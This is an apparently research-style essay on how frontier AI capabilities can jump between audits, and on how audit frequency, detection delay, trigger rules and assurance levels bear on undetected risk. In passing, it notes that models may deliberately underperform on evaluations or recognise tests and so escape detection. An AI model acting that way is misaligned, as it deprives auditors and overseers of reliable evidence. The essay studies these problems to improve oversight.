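Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change in the trend among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score to date rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year after that (13 to 18). The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The date of the change is less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Two straight lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets,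 depending on the statistical test, but Epoch AI did not compare them with a gradually steepening curve.

In the notation above, Epoch AI found evidence for c but not for J. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) used time horizons to reach a similar view, that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. The first good candidate for a jump came in spring 2026.

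### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not release it to the general public. METR measured an early version and reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide confidence interval. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out two months earlier and had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

This reading alone isn't evidence of a jump, because a 12-hour horizon that doubles every 131 days would reach 16.6 hours after 61 days, the gap between the two models. But it can't rule out a jump, because 16 hours was about the most the tasks could measure. When a model solves nearly every task, the point at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the longest tasks and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had called even the enlarged task set nearly saturated by February. When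 METR introduced that set, it acknowledged that only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times and the rest had estimates. When it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it added a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, calculated from public and internal benchmarks, gave a clearer signal. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fitted a line to eight earlier Anthropic models, which had improved by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. An index can measure progress for longer than a single set of tasks can, because its makers can keep adding harder benchmarks.

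Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had accelerated, but the result depended heavily on the starting point. Growth was 1.86 times faster if the new period began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times faster if it began with Opus 4.6. Mistaking a single jump for a faster trend would produce this kind of difference. Spread over the two months since Opus 4.6, a jump of 5.8 points looks like an extra 35 points a year.

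Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old line, which is within the usual scatter, so the jump seemed to be limited to Mythos Preview. A likely explanation is size, because Mythos was a new family of models, larger than Opus. However, Opus 4.7 came too soon to show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later work, because Anthropic must have done most of the training for Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help much.

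In June, METR (2026) ran a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. The results looked roughly on trend, and a little further evidence from Anthropic supported that impression. This counts against a second large jump but does little to show whether the trend has kept its old slope or become somewhat steeper.

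METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided more decisive evidence, drawing on Anthropic's unreleased models as well as its public ones. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI itself might account for about 80% of the acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. It also warned that the estimate could be too high if Anthropic's models had become overfitted to the benchmarks. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

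The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a pattern of one jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that this pattern no longer fits when the internal models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data well.

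The best reading is probably that capabilities both jumped and began improving faster, but it took seven months and access to confidential data to reach that conclusion. In April, an auditor could tell that Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, but not whether the next model would be too.

There is also a dispute about how much this matters outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. The tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than estimated from index scores. METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so some gap is unsurprising. But the comparison is less reassuring about hacking than about office work, because an attacker can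 often tell at once whether an attack has succeeded, which makes hacking rather like a benchmark.

### Gains without a new large training run

Watching for very large training runs is a poor way for auditors to predict capability jumps, because a model can improve a great deal after its most expensive stage of training.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows. A Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists models for which both the loss and Anthropic's index score are known:

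| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their index scores differ by 15.5 points, which is a year of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured after 2024. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3, so ranking these four models by pretraining alone would put the wrong one first. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

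These figures show that later training can produce large gains, but it is not always cheap. Companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning. The o1 model also spends more computation on each answer than GPT-4o, so the 15.5 points reflect both later training and this extra computation.

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI measured how extra computation affected o1's score on a difficult mathematics exam for American school pupils, without changing the model's weights. With one attempt at each problem, o1 got 74% right. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using another program to pick the best of 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

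Repeated attempts help most when someone can check the answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would then have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. In practice, attempts at the same task are not independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and a few more attempts might not have helped with those. Even so, a 5% success rate in an audit does not guarantee safety against an attacker with a large budget.

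Better prompts and tools can have a similar effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They estimated that most of the techniques improved a model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models in the review are old, and developers now build many of these techniques into their products, so the remaining gains may be smaller.

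Forecasters also have to allow for this. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for agents with little and with extensive work on their prompts, tools and surrounding software. An auditor who reports one number for a model is implicitly choosing one of these levels of effort.

Updates to an existing model can also bring sizeable gains. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139.3 in April 2025. A version specialised for longer reasoning scored 145.3 in July, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. In METR's data on Anthropic, two internal models share a date with a public model and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay thinks they are different checkpoints built on the same pretraining. If so, Anthropic had versions about three weeks ahead of those its customers were using.

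### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have recently made mistakes in both directions. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours.

The next errors were underestimates. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave only a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra had called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but noted that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, Mythos Preview had passed 15 hours.

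Some narrower forecasts did better. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview before METR had published a measurement. The prediction was based on the relation between index scores and time horizons in 14 earlier reasoning models. It agrees with METR's figure, but that figure is a minimum, so a forecast of 30 hours would have agreed with it too. Donahue also already had the model's benchmark results, and converting those into a time horizon is much easier than predicting the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

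METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

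### Watching for precursors

If nobody can reliably predict the next model's abilities, auditors can instead use a precursor strategy, testing the current model for weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. For example, a model should be able to break into a poorly defended network, or a well-defended one with hints, before it can break into a well-defended one unaided. When a model passes the easier test, the developer prepares safeguards for the harder ability.

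The strategy works only if the gap between the two abilities is longer than the time needed to test and act. Suppose the precursor appears at an index score of P and the dangerous ability at D, while scores grow at g points a year. If a jump of size J occurs in between, the warning time is

W = (D − P − J) / g.

This has to be longer than the wait until the next test, plus the time the test takes, plus the time the developer needs to respond. If auditors test every 30 days, each test takes two weeks, and new safeguards take six weeks, the total is 86 days.

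The table gives the warning time for a gap of 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. It covers Epoch AI's rate of 15.5 points a year and the 29 points a year of Anthropic's recent trend, each with and without a jump the size of Mythos Preview's.

| | 15.5 points a year | 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 188 days | 101 days |
| Jump of 5.8 points | 52 days | 28 days |

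86 days is enough if there is no jump, though only just at the faster rate, but after a jump the safeguards arrive too late at either rate. The 8-point gap is invented. Nobody has measured the real gap for most dangerous abilities, which is a serious weakness of the strategy.

The formula also assumes that capability rises smoothly, but it rises in steps, one with each new model. A warning comes only if someone tests a model whose score lies between P and D. At 29 points a year, a developer with a new model every three months gains about 7 points per model, so at least one model would usually fall within an 8-point gap. A jump of 5.8 points would increase the step to about 13, which could take the developer straight from a model that fails the easy test to one that passes the hard one. Testing checkpoints during training would make the steps smaller.

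A model can also improve without retraining, which shortens the warning further. If users can add the equivalent of 3 points with better tools and more attempts, the danger begins 3 points earlier than a test with ordinary tools suggests. Auditors therefore need to test with the best tools they can build and leave a margin for tools they haven't thought of.

Tests can also miss the precursor. METR's progress report warns that capable models may hold back on evaluations, so a model could appear to lack the weaker ability when it already has it. A test that every new model passes gives no warning either. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR's hardest tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's ability, so the judgement relied partly on the model being near the trend, an argument that is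 weakest just after a jump.

Auditors can get earlier warning by choosing a better precursor. Scoring the single steps of a long task, as in the dispute over emergent abilities, reveals progress while the rate of completed tasks is still near zero. Auditors can also pick an easier precursor. With a gap of 20 points instead of 8, the warning at the faster rate would be 252 days, or 179 days if there were a jump like Mythos Preview's. An easier precursor also causes more false alarms, because some models that pass the test will be far from dangerous, and a developer that has prepared for several threats that never came may respond more slowly to the next.

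## How the time between audits turns into undetected risk

When a capability jump comes without warning, nobody manages the extra risk until an auditor finds it. The detection delay is the time between a risky change and the auditor's report. It depends on how often audits begin, how long they take and how reliably they find what has changed. A short calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much each factor matters.

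### Calculating the delay

Suppose auditors start a new audit of a developer's strongest system every T years and take D years to report. Jumps large enough to undermine the last audit happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of at least one jump between the start of one audit and the start of the next is

1 − e^(−λT).

If λ is 2 jumps a year, this chance is 86% with annual audits and 39% with quarterly ones. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or 3.3 releases a year. A rate of 2 would therefore mean that three in five releases brought a jump. That is more than the 2026 record suggests, since Mythos Preview is the only clear candidate, but the rate also allows for some jumps from updates and new tools.

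A jump is equally likely at any point between two audits, so the average wait for the next audit to begin is T/2. The auditors then need a further D to report, which makes the mean detection delay

T/2 + D.

With quarterly audits that take six weeks each, the delay averages 88 days. Six weeks is fairly quick, since Gomez and colleagues give six to eight weeks for a "rapid assurance" review, an established kind of audit that offers only limited assurance.

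### How often to audit

Engineers face the same problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a hospital's standby generator. Nakagawa's *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, balances the cost of checking against the loss from failures that nobody has found yet. Let C be the cost of one audit and H the expected harm per year from an undetected jump. The yearly cost of the audits, plus the harm done while jumps wait for the next one, is

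C/T + λHT/2.

Rarer audits reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at an interval of

T* = √(2C/(λH)).

If an audit costs $0.5 million, each undetected jump causes harm at a rate of $50 million a year, and there are two jumps a year, the best interval between audits, T*, is 0.1 year, or about 37 days. Audits then cost $5 million a year, and the expected harm from jumps not yet detected is another $5 million a year.

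The formula is an approximation that works when jumps are rare within one interval. Nakagawa's exact equations give an interval of 35 days to minimize cost per detected failure and 39 days to minimize cost per year. These differences hardly matter, because even doubling or halving the best interval raises the total only from $10 million to $12.5 million. Auditing once a year would raise it to $50.5 million.

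The best audit frequency rises with the square root of how often jumps occur, so if jumps became four times as common, auditors would need to come only twice as often. The same rule can set different intervals for different parts of a company. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each safety claim at a pace that matches how quickly the things it depends on change. Suppose a company's rules for making decisions change a hundredth as often as its models, with the same C and H. Auditors would then check the rules a tenth as often, or about once a year, the interval Gomez and colleagues consider best suited to governance audits.

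### When the audit itself is too slow

The length of an audit, D, doesn't change the best interval between audits, but it adds λHD a year to the total cost because undetected jumps keep causing harm while the auditors work. For a six-week audit this is about $11.5 million, more than the $10 million for audits and waiting combined, and auditing more often would not reduce it. On a random day, there would be a 28% chance that at least one jump had happened that the auditors had not yet reported.

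Cutting the audit from six weeks to three would save almost $5.8 million a year. Halving its price would save $2.9 million, even if auditors used the savings to come more often. The delay during an audit costs more than the audits themselves and the wait between them combined whenever the audit's length, D, is greater than T*. That is the case here, since D is 42 days and T* is 37. With one jump a year instead of two, T* would be 52 days, and the delay during an audit would no longer cost more than the other two combined.

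Auditing more often can also make each audit slower. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* modelled this effect for COVID-19 tests, using data from a laboratory in Cambridge, England. When the interval between tests fell to five days, demand exceeded the laboratory's capacity and a backlog delayed results. Keeping demand slightly below capacity prevented more infections. AI auditors and the people they audit could run into the same limit. Gomez and colleagues note that every audit requires interviews, document requests and follow-up work, which take staff away from safety and engineering. They found few documented cases of quarterly or six-monthly audits, even in high-risk industries.

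### How quickly evidence aged for one AI product

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derived a similar square-root formula for AI products that drift over time and estimated the drift for a real product, a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its recorded interviews in batches about two weeks apart.

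The researchers estimated how far the agent's quality moved between batches when the company's records showed no update. Uncertainty about the quality, measured as a variance, is P just after an evaluation and grows by q each week, so after s weeks it is P + qs. After about five weeks, the standard deviation was as large as the biggest change the researchers had seen around any update. An evaluation older than that could no longer show whether a change of this size had happened. The five-week estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks.

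Most of the movement came in a few steps, so random jumps describe it better than smooth drift. The largest came in late May, seven weeks after the last recorded update. Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell whether the company had made an unrecorded change, the supplier had altered the underlying model, or the mix of candidates had shifted. Their scores measured things like delays and interruptions, not dangerous abilities, so the five-week figure can't be applied to audits of frontier models. But the case shows that an audit can go out of date without any sign in the developer's records.

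Zhang and Esposito also show that an evaluation reduces harm only if someone can act on the result. In their data, findings arrived every two weeks, but the company changed the live product only three times in five months. The time at risk is therefore longer than the detection delay, because it lasts until the developer responds. A six-week wait for new safeguards would add another $11.5 million a year to the example.

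### Audits that miss a jump

So far, every audit has caught every jump. Suppose instead that each audit catches an existing jump with probability p, independently of the others. On average it takes 1/p audits to find the jump. The first begins T/2 after the jump and each later one adds T, so the mean delay becomes

T(1/p − 1/2) + D.

If audits run every 37 days and each has a 50% chance of detecting a failure, the average wait before the successful audit begins is 55 days, up from 18 days when audits never miss. The interval that minimizes the combined cost of audits and waiting falls from 37 days to 21, and that minimum cost rises from $10 million to about $17 million. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and can miss failures.

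A quick, unreliable test can still detect capability jumps sooner than a slow, reliable one. A weekly test that catches half of all jumps and reports within a day has a mean delay of 11.5 days, compared with 88 days for a perfect six-week audit every quarter. The review *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19* describes a similar finding by Larremore and colleagues, that testing frequency and the speed of results mattered more than the test's sensitivity.

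This advantage disappears if the test misses the same jump every week for the same reason, as it might if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose 10% of jumps are invisible to every audit, and each stays hidden for a year until something else reveals it. They would add $10 million a year to the example, however often the audits took place. Engineers who assess safety equipment treat this as a separate problem. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* uses λτ/2 for the average share of time a device is broken without anyone knowing, where τ is the time between tests. Lundteigen (2007) adds a term for failures that the tests cannot reveal, which more frequent testing does not reduce.

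Estimates of how many items an auditor needs to sample rest on the same assumption of independence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce. If a quarter of the work would fail such a check, 17 randomly chosen checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But if the auditors' method misses a certain kind of failure, all 17 checks will miss it. Adding a second method with different weaknesses would then help more than repeating the first.

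### False alarms

Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. If a company runs 1,000 automated checks a year and each has a 1% chance of a false positive, it will get about ten false alarms. If there are also two real jumps that year and the checks catch both, five out of six alarms will be false. Following up all ten false alarms with full audits would cost $5 million and take 60 weeks of work, which is more than one team can do in a year, and real jumps would have to wait in the same queue.

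Repeating a check after each alarm would cut false alarms to about one every ten years if the errors were independent, but a mistake in the test itself would recur. The developer also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts, since a stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but later detection. *Minimum-Cost Checking Using Imperfect Information* accounts for this tradeoff by giving every false alarm a fixed cost.

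A change of examiner can be mistaken for a change in the system, or hide a real one. In Zhang and Esposito's study, a reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches of interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague, so the average scores stayed almost flat while the agent was improving. The researchers could correct for this only because the two reviewers had worked on the same batches. They recommend the same overlap when a company replaces an AI model that grades the tests.

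### How much models grow between audits

Capabilities also rise between audits without a jump. This doesn't affect the audit of a single model with fixed weights and tools, but it matters for any conclusion about a developer's models as a group, such as a finding that none of them yet needs stronger security.

If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates for models since 2023, then after t days it has grown by a factor of

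2^(t/131).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which means growth of 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold a year. Since 2024 the doubling time has been 89 days. The last column of the table adds the six weeks that the next audit takes, because people keep relying on the old report until the new one arrives.

| Time between audits | Growth, doubling every 131 days | Growth, doubling every 89 days | Safety margin with a six-week audit (131 days) |
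|---|---|---|---|
| 37 days | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 6 months | 2.6-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1 year | 6.9-fold | 17-fold | 8.6-fold |

Suppose a developer wants new safeguards ready before any of its models reaches a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. With quarterly audits, it has to start preparing when an audit finds a time horizon of 79 hours. With annual audits, it has to start at 19 hours, just above the minimum of 16 hours that METR reported for Mythos Preview. These figures don't include the time needed to build the safeguards, so the developer would have to start even earlier.

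A capability jump requires a further margin. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, and five months of growth at METR's rate is a factor of about 2.2. A quarterly audit would then need a margin of about 4.5-fold instead of twofold. Reassessing models whenever they seem much stronger may not remove the need for such large margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's plan on this point, because a jump may already be too large for the safeguards to handle by the time anyone notices it.

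### Where the calculation breaks down

In the formula, harm builds up at a steady rate until someone deals with the jump. But some harms, such as an attack that kills people, happen all at once and can't be undone. For these it makes more sense to limit the chance that an unreported jump exists at any given moment. Nakagawa similarly finds the longest inspection interval for a standby generator that keeps the chance of it being broken during a power cut below a chosen limit.

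In the notation above, that chance is at most λ(T/2 + D). To keep this bound below 5% with two jumps a year, the mean delay must be under about nine days. A six-week audit is too slow, however often the company runs it. A two-day check would be fast enough if the company ran it every two weeks and it missed nothing.

Jumps may not arrive at random either. They are likely to cluster around new models, and a company could also release a model just after an audit begins, which would double the average wait from T/2 to T. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* allows the frequency of checks to vary over time. If λ(t) is the current rate of jumps, the best number of checks per year is

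n(t) = √(λ(t)H/(2C)).

If jumps are nine times as likely in the month after a release, auditors should check three times as often during that month. Keller also gives a schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown, designed to make the worst-case result as good as possible.

Nobody knows H, and this problem is harder to get around. Zhang and Esposito had months of data on a single product and still couldn't calculate its best interval, because they didn't know the cost of an evaluation or the loss from a failure. For a frontier model, an estimate of H could plausibly be off by a factor of 100, which would change the best interval by a factor of ten. If H were $5 billion a year instead of $50 million, the interval in the example would fall from 37 days to less than four.

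The formula is still useful in reverse. Rearranged, it gives the harm at which a chosen interval would be the best one:

H = 2C/(λT²).

If each audit still costs $500,000 and there are two jumps a year, quarterly audits make sense if an undetected jump does about $8 million of harm a year, while annual audits make sense only if the harm is about $500,000 a year.

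## Rules that decide when a new audit is due

Nobody can calculate the best audit interval, so companies and regulators use rules to decide when to audit again. A rule can depend on the date, an event such as a release, a measured change in the system, or the amount of computing power used in training. Many combine several of these.

### Four kinds of trigger

Under a date trigger, an audit is due after a fixed time, such as six months. Its main advantage over the alternatives is that it works even if nobody suspects a change. But a change made the day after an audit goes unaudited for almost six months, and a company that knows the date can prepare for the audit.

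An event trigger makes an audit due when a listed event occurs, such as a release, a new tool or a serious incident. This times audits to when systems change most, but misses anything that isn't on the list. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2. 吕 (2026) reports in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* that Anthropic uses it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and has no plans to release it. A rule triggered only by public release would never lead to an audit of Model 2.

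People can also disagree about whether a triggering event has happened. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 required a new risk discussion when the company publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but gentic.news cites evidence that some outsiders had access weeks earlier. Whether the duty began in March or April depends on what counts as public deployment.

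With a measured-change trigger, someone runs the same tests on each new version and orders an audit if the results move by more than a set amount. Whether an audit is due can therefore depend on the choice of test. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index put Model 2 only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, a gap that *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench, a set of 449 real research problems from inside Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A trigger based on CoBench would probably have led to an audit of Model 2, while one based on the index might not have.

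Scores also vary by chance. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the difference between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of

√(2p(1 − p)/n).

For 449 tasks and a pass rate of one half, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3.3 percentage points. A trigger set at 3 points would go off by mistake more than a third of the time, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap as large as Model 2's 12.5 points.

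A company can also miss a large change by comparing each version with the one just before it. If a 5-point change triggers an audit and each of 20 updates adds 1 point, no single update triggers one, although the total change is 20 points. The company should instead compare each version with the last one that auditors examined.

The last kind of trigger is a multiple of training compute. It usually counts effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If E₀ is the effective compute of the last audited model and E that of the current one, an audit is due when

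E/E₀ ≥ k.

If a rule requires a new audit each time effective compute grows k-fold, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, an audit is due every ln k/ln g years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of ninefold annual growth, from three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient. At that rate, a fourfold trigger would require an audit about every 230 days. If the pace of progress doubled, to 81-fold growth a year, the interval would fall to 115 days with no change to the rule.

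A compute trigger can also go off during training, before anyone uses the model. But it misses improvements that take little compute. If each round of fine-tuning adds 1% of the model's original training compute, it takes 300 rounds to reach a fourfold increase, and a single round can add a dangerous skill. A compute trigger also misses new tools and the extra computation that a reasoning model uses on each answer.

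The table shows how each trigger would deal with five changes.

| Change | Date | Release | Measured change | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger model goes on sale | Caught late | Caught | Caught if the tests are hard enough | Caught |
| A little extra training adds a hacking skill | Caught late | Missed unless updates count | Caught if the tests cover hacking | Missed |
| The developer gives an old model a browser | Caught late | Missed unless new tools count | Caught if the tests use the browser | Missed |
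| Staff start using a stronger model that customers can't | Caught late if the audit covers internal models | Missed | Caught if someone tests it | Caught if it used enough compute |
| One customer's assistant drifts through its memory | Probably missed | Missed | Caught only if someone tests that copy | Missed |

None of the four triggers catches every change, and the customer's assistant is a problem for all of them. A date trigger is a useful backstop for the other changes, as long as the audit covers more than the company's best-known product.

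### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to combine several of these triggers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They were concerned that an audit could describe the system examined correctly and still give a wrong picture of the company. For example, an auditor might examine a well-controlled public chatbot and never see a riskier internal model, or might test a system before the developer relaxes a filter or changes which requests go to which model.

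AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Each level requires more time and access than the one below, and prices range from a few hundred thousand dollars for an audit to several million a year.

| Level | Length | Access | What could still escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system through an external interface, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
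| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the systems' internals, safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, records of computing power, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | New methods of evasion, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

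At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for how it works. They might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure. They also compare the model they tested with the one customers use, for example by checking whether their statistical signatures match.

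Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought auditors could already perform AAL-1 and might be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

A higher assurance level doesn't automatically mean more recent evidence. An AAL-2 audit includes only some monitoring and takes several months, so its oldest findings can be out of date when the report appears. Auditors watch major training runs and releases as they happen only at AAL-3.

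### Certificates that lapse

To match checks to the pace of change, auditors would examine slow-changing areas, such as governance, safety culture and security, in depth once or twice a year. A training run, release or incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the system's settings, behaviour and use.

Brundage and colleagues want to connect these checks through certificates that can lapse. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system. It would also define which changes are material, or large enough to require another evaluation. After a material change, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower one until auditors had reviewed it. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and auditors would try not to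 overreact to minor ones.

Other industries have similar arrangements. Organisations certified for information security have to maintain their controls and correct weaknesses as conditions change. In aviation, an organisation has to seek an amendment to its certificate if a change in its activities means it no longer meets the requirements. However, AI companies may update their products much more often, and the effects can be subtle or gradual.

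The proposal does not set its most important threshold, which is how large a change in capability should trigger recertification. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this or on what else should trigger it, whereas accountants have thresholds for deciding when an error is material.

How long a certificate lasts depends heavily on which changes count as material. As a rough calculation, suppose a company releases 3.3 models a year, changes its system prompt monthly and adds four tools a year, for a total of 19.3 changes. If every change is material, a certificate lasts an average of 19 days, less time than a typical AAL-1 audit takes. If only one in ten is material, it lasts about 189 days. A company and its auditor who defined "material" differently could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether its certificate was valid.

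It may make more sense to define a material change as one that could overturn the audit's conclusion than to set a fixed threshold. If an audit found a model 12 points below a dangerous level on some scale, a 3-point rise might not matter much. If the model was only 4 points below, the same rise would use up most of the margin. It would therefore help for auditors to state the remaining margin in their report. But this approach requires knowing where the dangerous level is, and for many abilities nobody knows.

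### How companies' own rules have changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the dangerous level even with six times as much effective compute.

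Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026) includes a review of its first year, when one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline because staff wanted more time to bring out the model's abilities. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A three-day delay for better tests is reasonable, but doubling the interval raises the average wait for the next round from about 45 days to 91.

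In one risk area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It judged the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Eighteen months after that review, Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of the company's trend.

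Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports that cover Anthropic's models together. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes all models publicly available on that date, and internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

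Anthropic must publish an additional analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models do, in which case it has 30 days to publish. The 30 days begin when the company reaches this conclusion, so a slow decision pushes back the deadline. Anthropic also promises either to keep the safeguards described in a report or to disclose noteworthy changes, generally in the next report.

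These are rules for self-assessment, and most Risk Reports don't need an outside audit. External review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk are right.

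OpenAI also began with a compute trigger. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organised around deployments instead. It covers new frontier models, internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do, deployment changes that make an earlier safety report no longer applicable, and small updates that turn out to bring unexpectedly large gains. An internal safety group reviews the reports before deployment, and OpenAI publishes findings with each frontier release.

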